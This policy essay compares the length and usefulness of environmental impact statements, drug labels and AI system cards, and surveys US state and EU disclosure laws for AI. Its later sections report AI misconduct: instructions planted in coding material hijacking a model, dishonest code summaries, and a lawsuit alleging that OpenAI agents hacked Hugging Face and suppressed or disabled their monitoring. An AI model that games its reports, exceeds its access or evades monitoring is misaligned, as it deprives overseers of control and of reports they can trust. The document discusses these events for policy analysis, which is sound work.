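The 1978 rules set a normal length of under 150 pages for a final statement, or under 300 for an unusually broad or complex project. Only about 7 per cent of the statements from 2013 to 2018 had 150 pages or fewer. That figure somewhat understates compliance, because the count includes material outside the limit, such as summaries and lists of contributors. When the Council on Environmental Quality excluded this material from its count for the 2018 statements, 19 per cent met the 150-page limit and 51 per cent had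 300 pages or fewer.

Some of the extra pages come from outside review. The average final statement was 86 pages longer than its draft, and most of the added pages are usually comments and the agency's replies. A reader who wants to know what is wrong with a project might learn more from those pages than from the agency's own chapters.

### The arithmetic of litigation-proofing

A simple calculation shows why a cautious agency keeps adding text. Let *c* be the cost of writing a passage, *p* the chance that leaving it out makes the agency lose in court, and *L* the cost of losing, including delays and further study. The expected cost of leaving the passage out is *p* × *L*, so the drafter adds it whenever

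*c* < *pL*

Suppose the passage about bats would cost $20,000 to write, and losing in court would cost $10 million. If the chance of losing over the omission is 0.3 per cent, the expected loss, *pL*, is 0.003 × $10 million = $30,000. The drafter adds the passage because this exceeds the cost of writing it, even though there is a 99.7 per cent chance that the agency would not have lost over the omission.

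The same reasoning applies to every other subject an opponent might raise. Suppose there are 100 such subjects, with the same costs and independent risks, and each takes up five pages of 500 words.

| | Leave out all 100 | Add all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $0 | $2 million |
| Chance of losing over one of them | 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 26% | 0% |
| Expected cost of losing | $2.6 million | $0 |
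| Extra pages | 0 | 500 |
| Extra reading time at 240 words a minute | 0 | About 17 hours |

All these numbers are invented. By adding everything, the agency is about $600,000 better off, and each reader has another 17 hours of text. The calculation leaves out the reader's time and the value of the passage to anyone making a decision. The drafter would add the five pages on bats even if there were no bats near the bridge, as long as a judge might expect those pages.

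Adding 100 passages to a statement doesn't eliminate the risk, because opponents can look for a subject it still leaves out. Bennon and Wilson call this a game of "cat and mouse".

Cheaper writing would make the problem worse. With these figures, a passage is worth adding if the chance of losing without it is more than 1 in 500. If software cut the cost of writing it to $200, a chance of 1 in 50,000 would be enough.

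### Whether lawsuits are to blame

The calculation shows that fear of lawsuits could make statements longer, but not how much longer it makes them. Bennon and Wilson think the effect is large. They followed 355 transport and energy projects with final impact statements from 2010 to 2018. Of these, 100 projects (28 per cent) faced lawsuits, and 89 of those faced a claim under NEPA.

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, argue that critics exaggerate the burden of NEPA litigation. They analysed government figures on 1,499 lawsuits (court opinions, according to their abstract) filed from 2001 to 2013, and estimated that opponents challenged only about one NEPA decision in 450. The number of suits fell by 30 per cent over the period, faster than the number of final impact statements did.

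The two studies differ mainly in what they count. About 95 per cent of decisions under NEPA are "categorical exclusions", for types of action agencies have already judged to have no significant effect. Most of the rest need only an environmental assessment, which is shorter than an impact statement. Ruple and Race include all of these decisions in their figure of one in 450. Their rates for impact statements alone are much higher.

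| What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| All NEPA decisions that opponents challenged, 2001–2013 | 0.22% |
| Final impact statements that led to a court ruling on their adequacy, 2001–2013 | 16.1% |
| Final impact statements that courts held inadequate, 2005–2013 | 6.9% |
| Large transport and energy projects with an impact statement that opponents took to court, 2010–2018 | 28% |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* (2025) makes the same objection to the figure of one in 450, noting that exclusions cover even picnics. It also says that energy infrastructure "very rarely" qualifies for an exclusion. But exclusions made up 91 per cent of the energy-related reviews in a large public collection of NEPA documents, most of them from 2000 to 2025. Many of those exclusions were for small actions such as research grants, so the claim may still be right about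 large power projects.

Rare lawsuits can still affect every document, because drafters don't know in advance which statement opponents will challenge. The share that courts hold inadequate also understates the risk agencies faced before they added whatever protective text they thought they needed. A low share could mean that the text worked. If losing costs $10 million, even the 6.9 per cent rate means an expected loss of $690,000 per statement.

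Differences between industries fit this explanation. Solar projects spent an average of 2.4 years in the NEPA process, compared with 9.6 years for new highways, but opponents sued over 64 per cent of the solar projects and only 26 per cent of the highways. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private investors, who often pay for solar projects, lose money with every month of delay and so prefer to finish the statement and risk a lawsuit. Highway agencies spend public money and can keep revising. In the calculation above, delay raises the cost of each extra passage for the investor, who therefore adds fewer.

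Ruple and Race noticed a similar pattern among government agencies. Those that took longer over their statements tended to face fewer lawsuits, although the relationship was not statistically significant. They see this as a reason not to hurry agencies. It could equally mean that writing statements to withstand lawsuits works, or that some kinds of project attract more opposition.

An early study of the Army Corps of Engineers, cited by Bennon and Wilson, found that staff put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed an impact statement. Controversial projects may deserve more study, so some of the Corps's extra effort may have been justified.

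Neither side has measured how many pages the fear of lawsuits adds. It probably adds many, but its effect is hard to separate from that of new rules, which explained most of the growth in American company reports, because judges wrote many of NEPA's detailed requirements while deciding lawsuits. For example, when the court in the Gillham Dam case called for the statement to include opponents' criticism, it gave later drafters a new rule to follow and another ground on which they could lose a lawsuit.

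### The Supreme Court's ruling of May 2025

The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, wrote some 3,600 pages about a proposed 88-mile line in Utah's Uinta Basin, or about 41 pages per mile. A federal appeals court still ruled against the Board for not considering enough of the effects of related projects, such as oil drilling in the basin and refining elsewhere.

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court voted 8–0 to reverse that ruling. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, NEPA did not require the Board to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, and the appeals court should have given the Board "substantial" deference. That deference covers which subjects an agency includes and what it writes about them. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the majority also urged agencies to stop producing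 such long statements.

In the invented example, a ruling like this lowers *p*. If the chance of losing over the bats falls from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent, *pL* falls from $30,000 to $10,000, and the $20,000 passage is no longer worth writing. The cost of losing may fall too, because Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects courts to let more projects go ahead even when they find an error in the statement.

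But drafters respond to the risk they perceive, and the first commentators disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. Hogan Lovells thought the Court had "fundamentally altered" judicial review, while Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standards or announced new ones. A cautious lawyer might keep the discussion of bats in the statement until lower courts have decided more cases.

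It is still unclear whether the Court's ruling has made statements shorter. The median statement in the 2010s took 3.6 years from the first public notice to the decision, so agencies had already begun many of the statements they finished in the year or two after the ruling. The best recent page counts also compare statements from before and after June 2023, when Congress changed the page limits, so they can't isolate an effect of the ruling.

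### What the 2023 page limits changed

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 turned the recommended limits into law. The main text of an impact statement, not counting appendices, can have up to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is of "extraordinary complexity".

*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) compares energy-related statements from before and after the law. The study was done for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes low-emission energy. It counts every 500 words of main text as a page, following a definition in federal rules that the government has since withdrawn.

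| Energy-related impact statements | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 317 pages | 269 pages |
| Median length | 260 pages | 212 pages |
| Time to read one of mean length, at 240 words a minute | 11 hours | 9.3 hours |

The mean fell by 15 per cent and the median by 18 per cent. The earlier average of 661 pages covers all subjects and counts pages as printed, so comparing it with 269 would greatly overstate what the law achieved.

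Many agencies still exceed the limits. After the law, 32 per cent of the statements had 150 pages or fewer, 33 per cent had 151 to 300, and 35 per cent had more than 300. Statements in the middle group comply only if their projects were extraordinarily complex, so the compliance rate is between 32 and 65 per cent.

The page limit may not have caused the whole reduction, because the law also set a two-year deadline for impact statements, which could have shortened them on its own. But agencies had begun some of the later statements before the law passed, so the law's full effect could be larger. Zapatka and Landau call the reduction "real, but modest" and stress that they found only a correlation.

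A limit of this size would hardly affect AI developers. The Claude Fable 5 system card has roughly 80,000 words, which is only about 160 pages by this method of counting.

The exemption for appendices is a more serious weakness. A drafter worried about a lawsuit can move the passage on bats to an appendix, where it probably still offers some protection in court. Appendices were already longer than the main text on average before 2023, and Zapatka and Landau didn't measure whether they have grown since, so the total length could have stayed the same or increased.

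Moving text to an appendix can still help readers, depending on what the agency moves. Suppose 10 findings that could change a decision are spread evenly through a 400-page statement. The agency keeps 150 pages in the main text and moves the other 250 to an appendix. A reader has time for 75 pages, chosen at random from the main text.

| Version | Findings in the main text | Findings the reader meets, on average |
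|---|---|---|
| Original, 400 pages | 10 | 75/400 × 10 = 1.9 |
| Shortened, with mostly background moved | 9 | 75/150 × 9 = 4.5 |
| Shortened, with mostly findings moved | 3 | 75/150 × 3 = 1.5 |

In this invented case, the reader gains if at least four of the ten findings stay in the main text. An honest drafter can manage that fairly easily, but an agency that wants its project approved has a reason to put the awkward findings in the appendix and can use the page limit as an excuse.

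Zapatka and Landau did not assess quality, so their page counts do not show whether the shorter statements are any good. Ruple and Race argued against strict limits in 2020 because courts would still demand a hard look, and an agency with less room might fail to show that it had taken one. Its opponents could then win more cases, and the delays could exceed the time saved. Ruple and Race had no data on what happens to statements written under strict limits, and the 2025 ruling has probably weakened their argument by making courts more deferential to agencies.

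Zapatka and Landau also recommend giving sections the same names in every statement, which would make long documents easier to use without removing anything. A reader who wants to know how projects affect the view now has to look under "Visual Resources" in Bureau of Land Management statements, "Aesthetics" in Department of Energy statements and "Scenic Resources" in Forest Service statements.

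## Drug labels and standard summary boxes

American drug labels already have the uniform section names that Zapatka and Landau want for impact statements. The label is the full prescribing information for health professionals, not the sticker on the bottle. It has 17 standard sections on subjects such as dosage, side effects and clinical studies. Even so, *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) calls these labels "lengthy and difficult to navigate".

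### Who writes the label, and who sues over it

The drug's maker drafts the label from a template, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the draft and approves the final text. The company must then keep the label up to date. If it learns of a new danger, it can add or strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Most other changes need approval first, so a company can add a warning more easily than it can delete one.

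A patient harmed by a drug can sue the company under state law for failing to warn of the danger. The company can lose such a case over one omitted side effect, but a patient would find it hard to sue because the list was too long. At a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, one speaker said companies fear liability for omitting even theoretical drug interactions.

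In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect its manufacturer, Wyeth, from a lawsuit under state law over an inadequate warning. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, had lost her forearm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan straight into a vein and some of it reached an artery. The label already warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery. It did not specifically warn about injecting the drug straight into a vein, although using a drip almost eliminates the risk. The jury set damages at $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

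The verdict gives companies a reason to make serious warnings clearer, but also to mention every danger they can think of. By the calculation used for impact statements, a $1,000 line is worth adding if the chance of losing $7.4 million without it is more than 1 in 7,400.

More text on the label might not have saved Levine's arm. There was evidence that the clinician exceeded the labeled dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. The jury still found that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, but the dissenting justices doubted that finding.

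### Seventy side effects per drug

Jon Duke and colleagues (2011) used software to count the side effects listed on 5,602 drug labels, all taken from a federal website on 17 December 2009. The figures below come from Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* and from a summary on the website Better Health.

| Labels | Different side effects per label |
|---|---|
| All labels, mean | 69.8 |
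| All labels, median | 49 |
| Longest list | 525 |
| 200 most commonly dispensed drugs, median | 79 |
| Other drugs, median | 47 |

The software found 534,125 mentions of side effects, or about 95 per label. The average label listed only about 70 different side effects, so roughly a quarter of the mentions were probably repeats.

Newer drugs had significantly more side effects on their labels than older ones, although the numbers were highest for drugs approved in the 1980s and 1990s. Duke and colleagues were not surprised, because newer drugs go through stricter trials and closer monitoring, and widely used drugs generate more reports of side effects. If they are right, some of the extra length reflects better knowledge. But widely used drugs also have more potential plaintiffs, so listing side effects to guard against lawsuits would produce a similar pattern, and a count of side effects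 cannot separate the two causes.

### How a long list weakens a serious warning

A reader who remembers ten random items from a list of 20 side effects has a 50 per cent chance of remembering the one that could be fatal. With 70 items, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Readers may also learn from experience that most warnings don't matter to them, and stop reading. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) repeated a concern from 1979 that listing theoretical hazards can make meaningful warnings lose their "significance". It added that exaggerating risks could discourage people from using a beneficial drug.

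Labels give doctors some help with this. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (Wu, Ingle and colleagues, 2019) describes three levels, from the boxed warning for the most serious dangers, through "Warnings and Precautions", to "Adverse Reactions". Patients get less help. Wang and colleagues cite the patient guide for the antipsychotic Abilify, which lists nausea, dizziness, insomnia and other effects without showing which are common and which affect fewer than one patient in a hundred.

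There is little direct evidence that long lists make doctors miss serious warnings. Duke and colleagues wrote only that the excess "may" reduce doctors' comprehension, and they did not test readers. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019) found that it is often unclear how even a single change to a safety label affects doctors and patients.

In 51 outpatient practices around Boston in 2002, about 7 in 1,000 patients received a prescription that violated a boxed warning, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive. This suggests that doctors mostly follow the most prominent warnings, but it doesn't show how often they ignore them, because the figure includes many patients who would never have needed a drug with such a warning.

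Other evidence comes from hospital software that warns doctors as they prescribe. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* includes a study in which actual or potential harm from drugs followed 16.5 per cent of the alerts that doctors wrongly overrode and about 2.7 per cent of those they rightly overrode. So ignoring a good warning is dangerous, but this comparison does not show that doctors ignored good warnings because they saw too many bad ones.

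### The half-page summary

The FDA's 2006 rule put a summary called "Highlights of Prescribing Information" at the front of the label. It can fill at most half a page, not counting any boxed warning. A table of contents follows, and then the full text in a fixed order, with the sections that doctors consult most near the front.

Several features of the rule would also help readers of system cards:

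- Each item in Highlights has a number that shows where to find the details.
- Highlights lists recent major changes to the label, with their dates.
- If a drug has no known contraindications (conditions that rule out its use), the company must write "none" instead of leaving the section out.
- The company needs the FDA's approval for all but minor changes to Highlights, so it cannot quietly drop an awkward finding.

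Doctors, pharmacists and patient groups supported Highlights. Most manufacturers opposed it because they feared that doctors would read nothing else and that patients would sue over whatever didn't fit in the half page. The FDA answered that federal law would block a lawsuit if the missing information appeared elsewhere in the label. That assurance became much weaker three years later, when the Supreme Court refused in *Wyeth v. Levine* to defer to the FDA's views on such lawsuits.

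Some commenters asked the FDA to compare labels with and without Highlights before requiring it. The FDA considered this unnecessary because it had already surveyed doctors, held focus groups and studied labels for non-prescription drugs. In the study of non-prescription labels, a standard format with short blocks of text helped people make correct decisions and read faster. In a survey about vaccine labels, 71 per cent of doctors said they would use labels more if there was a summary. But these results do not show whether doctors prescribe more safely with Highlights.

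Duke and colleagues concluded that the FDA's 2006 guidelines did not appear to have reduced over-warning. But the labels they studied date from December 2009, when the new format was compulsory mainly for drugs approved since mid-2005. The new format also keeps the long list of side effects later in the label, after the Highlights summary, so counting side effects is a poor test of whether the summary helps.

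In *An Interactive User Interface for Drug Labeling to Improve Readability and Decision-Making*, Abedtash and Duke point out that Highlights covers only the effects that are most severe or frequent in patients generally, while a doctor usually has a question about one patient, such as whether a drug might be causing that patient's muscle pain. They built a web page that marks the patient's conditions in the label and hides irrelevant sections, such as the one on pregnancy when the patient is a man. They had not yet measured whether it helped doctors.

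A good layout also can't supply information that the label lacks. Wang and colleagues cite a study of new cancer drugs whose labels included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important.

### The drug facts box trials

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, researchers at Dartmouth, tested a more radical summary for patients, a one-page "drug facts box" with a table of the drug's benefits and side effects. Their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, described in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, has one column for people with insomnia who took Lunesta and one for people who took a sugar pill.

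The second column shows how much of an effect is due to the drug. In an invented example, if 12 per cent of people who took the drug and 9 per cent of people who took the sugar pill got headaches, the drug probably caused headaches in about 3 people in 100. Readers can't work this out from a label that only lists "headache".

The researchers published two randomised trials in 2009. They recruited adults aged 35 to 70 by dialling random telephone numbers, and sent them advertisements for two drugs. One group's advertisements came with drug facts boxes, and the other's with the usual page of small print. Participants answered questions by post. The table combines figures from The Doctor Will See You Now, Real Health and Dartmouth Medicine.

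| Trial | Participants | What the researchers measured | With the box | With small print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn drugs | 231 | Chose the more effective drug | 68% | 31% |
| Heart drugs | 219 | Correctly judged how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

If the two heartburn groups were the same size, about 79 people who were given the box chose the better drug, compared with about 36 who weren't. In the second trial, 65 per cent of people given the small print overestimated the drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

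The effects are large, but the participants made an imaginary choice at home, not a decision about their own treatment. The heartburn result may also depend partly on wording. According to Real Health, the box for the weaker drug described the way it worked as less effective, so some participants may have relied on that description instead of comparing the numbers.

Later research also supports short, clear explanations. In an online trial with about 3,000 people, a 23-word explanation led 12 per cent more participants to choose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one known only to improve cholesterol (American Medical News, 2011). *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, a randomised survey, tested facts boxes among other formats and found that they helped people understand side effects better than standard leaflets did.

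### Why the FDA did not require the box

In 2009, an FDA advisory committee on risk communication unanimously urged the agency to adopt the box, according to The Dartmouth's *FDA considers drug fact boxes* (2009). The committee also wanted rigorous evaluation and more work on how to provide further detail. The next year, Congress told the FDA to decide whether putting standard summaries with numbers in advertisements and other promotional material would improve health care decisions.

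The FDA decided against requiring standard summary boxes. *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* gives the main reason, which is that no single format would suit every drug. Eight FDA medical officers had tried writing boxes in 2007 and 2008. They liked the idea but had difficulty with drugs that had several uses or many clinical trials. At a meeting in 2011, one adviser asked how to choose which risks to include, since a risk can matter because it is severe, common, lasting or well established.

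The FDA also ran three studies of drug advertisements. Percentages and simple frequencies, such as "85 out of 100", helped people recall a drug's benefits and risks. Including results for people who took a placebo helped both consumers and doctors. But in one study, adding numbers did not change people's opinions of the drug or their intention to take it. People in the Dartmouth trial instead had to choose between two drugs, and numbers may be more useful for comparing options than for judging one alone.

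The FDA accepted that a box might work for drugs with a single use and straightforward trial results. Its objection is therefore a good reason not to require the box for every drug, but a weaker reason to have no requirement at all.

### A facts box for an AI model

The drug facts box probably worked because it had few fields, gave numbers for both benefits and harms, and included a comparison group. The Dartmouth trials tested the box as a whole, so they cannot show how much each feature contributed, but the FDA's studies support including numbers and a comparison group. An AI developer could easily write a box with few fields and already has some of the numbers. The example below uses results and ratings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.

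| Question | Fable 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often did instructions planted in coding material hijack it? | 0.41% of attempts | 2.09% for Opus 4.8 |
| How often did it summarise code dishonestly? | 4.6% of the time | 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 |
| Could a state attacker gain access to its biological abilities without the safeguards? | "A significant chance", given a determined attempt | None |
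| Could Anthropic's models cause significant harm by acting against its wishes? | "Very low" risk | Higher than before Mythos Preview |

The first two rows work much like a drug facts box, though each compares the new model with a different older one. A developer that could choose the comparison for each row could make a new model look better than it is, so a standard box would need a fixed rule, such as always using the previous model. That comparison suits a buyer deciding whether to upgrade. Someone deciding whether to use AI at all needs to know how people perform without it, so human scores like those STREAM asks for would be more useful.

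The table has no row for benefits. Anthropic's card reports many capability results, but a high test score does not show how much a firm would gain from using the model. In a closer equivalent to a drug trial, two randomly chosen groups of staff would do the same work, one with the model and one without.

The last two rows have no measured rate, and more testing may not provide one. Researchers can count headaches because many people in a trial get them, but they cannot estimate the rate of a catastrophe that way if it has never happened. Even the 0.41 per cent applies only to the attacks in Anthropic's test, and real attackers can change their methods once they learn what fails.

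One of the FDA's advisers recommended giving numbers where the evidence is firm and a short description where it is very uncertain. An AI developer could do the same and write "no measured rate" for any risk that lacks one, much as a drug company has to write "none" under contraindications when none are known. The developer should also put the most serious risks in the top rows, even if they have no numbers, because readers might otherwise pay more attention to a precise figure for a smaller problem.

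## AI disclosure laws and lawsuits against developers

Under the new AI disclosure laws, a developer decides what to write without prior approval, and the authorities can take the developer to court afterwards. The FDA, by contrast, approves the wording of a drug label before doctors read it.

### What three American states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a "transparency report" by the day it releases such a model. The report must give the developer's website and contact method, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

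Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of four things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- any other steps they took under their own safety framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This covers the model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

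The seven facts work like structured fields, but readers learn little from most of them about whether a model is dangerous. They learn more from the four summaries, which developers can write as free text of any length. The California Legislature called for "standardized" reporting in its findings, yet two developers can comply with the law while running different tests and describing the results under different headings.

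SB 53 isn't the reason some system cards are so long. A report with 300 words for each summary and 100 words for the seven facts together would total 1,300 words, less than 2 per cent of the length of the Claude Fable 5 card. Anthropic's Claude 4 card was already at least 103 pages long four months before the governor signed the bill.

Under SB 53, developers can put the required information in a system card instead of a separate report. They must publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on their website, but the law has no rule about where in the card it should go, so a summary on page 160 would probably comply. The FDA fixed this problem for drug labels by putting a Highlights section at the front.

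New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires the same report. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) goes further than California's law on the safety framework, a separate document about the developer's general procedures. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle ten subjects, such as risk thresholds and security, while California requires them to describe only how they approach these subjects. They must also file a form with fixed fields, but these cover the company's addresses, main owners and contacts, not the model. A new state office can consider further reporting requirements, so it could later add fields for test results.

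The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a similar company form. It also requires the four risk summaries in a "machine-readable format", which it does not define. Software can read four long paragraphs on a web page, but it can reliably compare two models' scores only if each score has a labelled field. Illinois's requirements for a published safety framework and annual independent audits do not start until 2028.

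### The European report for a regulator

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, or they can show this another way. The Code includes two kinds of document.

The Model Documentation Form is more structured. The European Commission presents it as an easy way for developers to record what the AI Act requires. The form marks who each item is for, so a company building a product on the model can skip the items meant only for regulators.

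The Safety and Security Model Report, for models that pose the greatest risks, is mostly free text, but the list of required contents is much more demanding than California's. Among other things, the developer must provide:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- a description of how the model differs from the developer's other models
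- all test results relevant to the risks, with human scores for comparison where applicable
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- for updates, a changelog that explains how and why the report has changed

Several of these would fill gaps in published system cards. None of the three cards that Reed and colleagues examined included even a sample question, and a developer required to choose samples at random cannot pick only flattering ones.

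The samples could also make the report very long. If a developer has 40 relevant tests and the average sample is 500 words, the samples alone would come to 40 × 5 × 500 = 100,000 words, more than the whole Fable 5 card. The length matters less than it would in a public document, because the main reader is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its staff can read the samples they need to check the developer's interpretation and skip the rest.

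The Code also has provisions that can limit length. Developers can refer to reports they have already given the AI Office, cover several closely connected models in one report, and reuse earlier assessments that still apply. The level of detail should be proportionate to the risk.

If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report at once. The interim report needs to include only the reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The drafters thought a regulator needed to see the argument that the model was safe enough to release straight away, but could wait for most of the test results. Their choice is a useful guide to what a short summary should contain.

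The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But the developer can send it through a secure channel, so the public may see only a summary. A model's buyers could then be unable to read the most informative document about it.

### What a false or missing statement costs

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Seven facts and free-text summaries | Same, plus a company form | Same as New York, but with machine-readable summaries | Free text with a detailed list of contents |
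| Length limit | None | None | None | None |
| Redaction | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons | Same | Same | Only if national security law requires it |
| Reference to earlier documents | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Allowed for information the AI Office already has |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

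In the three states, developers that redact a document must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. No rule covers whether a report can rely on earlier documents. This could cause problems for developers that publish short updates, as OpenAI does, because the report must contain the required summaries and a link to an older card might not be enough.

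SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer sincerely believed that its filter stopped nearly all dangerous requests but had never tested the filter, the claim would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording.

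The 1995 safe harbour rewards companies for adding warnings, whereas this exception in SB 53 better protects a developer that has evidence for what it wrote. That could also make cards longer, but descriptions of tests are more useful to readers than another general warning.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Lawmakers reduced California's maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

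By the calculation used for impact statements, a passage that costs $1,000 to write is worth adding if leaving it out carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million penalty. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so a €1,000 passage would be worth adding if leaving it out carried more than a 1 in 300,000 chance of the maximum fine. A regulator might impose much less. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules only in August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

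The state laws also give developers a reason to promise less, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to break. A dispute in February 2026 shows how much can depend on the wording. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI answered that it did not need the safeguards in question because the model lacked "long-range autonomy", and cited its system card as evidence that it had completed its tests. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of refusing to admit that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release.

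A system card can serve as a legal defence as well as a source of information, so a developer has a reason to record every test and internal review that supports its decision, even if few readers need the details.

### Anthropic's cards before and after the law

Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, after the governor had signed SB 53 but before the law took effect. In the abstract, Anthropic (2025) describes the card as an account of its evaluations of the model. In the summary of the June 2026 card for Fable 5, Anthropic uses more legal-sounding language, saying that it tested the model's overall risk as outlined in its Responsible Scaling Policy and its "Frontier Compliance Framework", which it wrote to comply with SB 53.

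That reference is the clearest addition, but Anthropic didn't use it consistently. In the corresponding paragraph of the Claude Sonnet 5 card, released three weeks after Fable 5, Anthropic mentions only the older policy. SB 53's main subjects were not new. Anthropic had reported its tests for biological and chemical weapons in detail in the Claude 4 card, and its voluntary policy already required it to assess catastrophic risks.

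Later cards are more evidence that the law doesn't determine length. The Fable 5.1 card was about a third shorter than the Fable 5 card, though the same law applied to both. SB 53 has probably had a larger effect on other documents. Developers now have to publish a framework and justify any material change to it within 30 days. They also send California's emergency services office a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't read those summaries, because lawmakers removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements before passing the bill.

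Small changes of wording do not necessarily show the influence of lawyers. On 10 February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic corrected a commitment in its Opus 4.6 card from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" above a certain level of capability. The extra word narrows the promise, but Anthropic said it made the change to match the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. On the same day it also added links and changed a test score by 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary editing could explain all these corrections.

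The legal incentives make it plausible that lawyers influence system cards, but researchers would need drafts, internal comments or testimony from the people who wrote the cards to tell which sentences lawyers added or removed.

### Lawsuits that use a developer's own words

The lawsuits so far rely largely on older laws about deceptive business practices and public harm. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

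Part of the evidence for California's claim that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive comes from OpenAI itself (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise.

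OpenAI, by contrast, cites its publications as evidence of openness. A spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, which included publishing technical and independent reports. Both sides can be right, since a report can show that a company is being open about a danger and also that it knows about it.

OpenAI published the two reports after the July attack, so they are better evidence of a continuing problem than of what the company knew beforehand. The state also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). To show this, it needs evidence from before July, and the system cards for earlier models are an obvious place to look.

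According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public knew of at most a third, which may be the most damaging comparison for OpenAI. There may be an innocent explanation, such as several minor incidents with the same cause, but a longer system card would not have helped readers if it left out most of the cases.

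SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the July attack. A "critical safety incident" under that law generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out that deception doesn't count. The July attack began in a hacking test, but as KQED points out, the models had no instructions to break into another company's servers, so lawyers could argue over whether this exclusion applies. The transparency report might not have covered the attack either, because developers don't have to publish one until they make a model available to others.

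The older laws can also be more expensive for a developer. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Suppose 100,000 Californians read one misleading statement. Each entity would owe $2,500 if the court counted the statement as one violation, but $250 million if it counted one violation per reader, which is far more than the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

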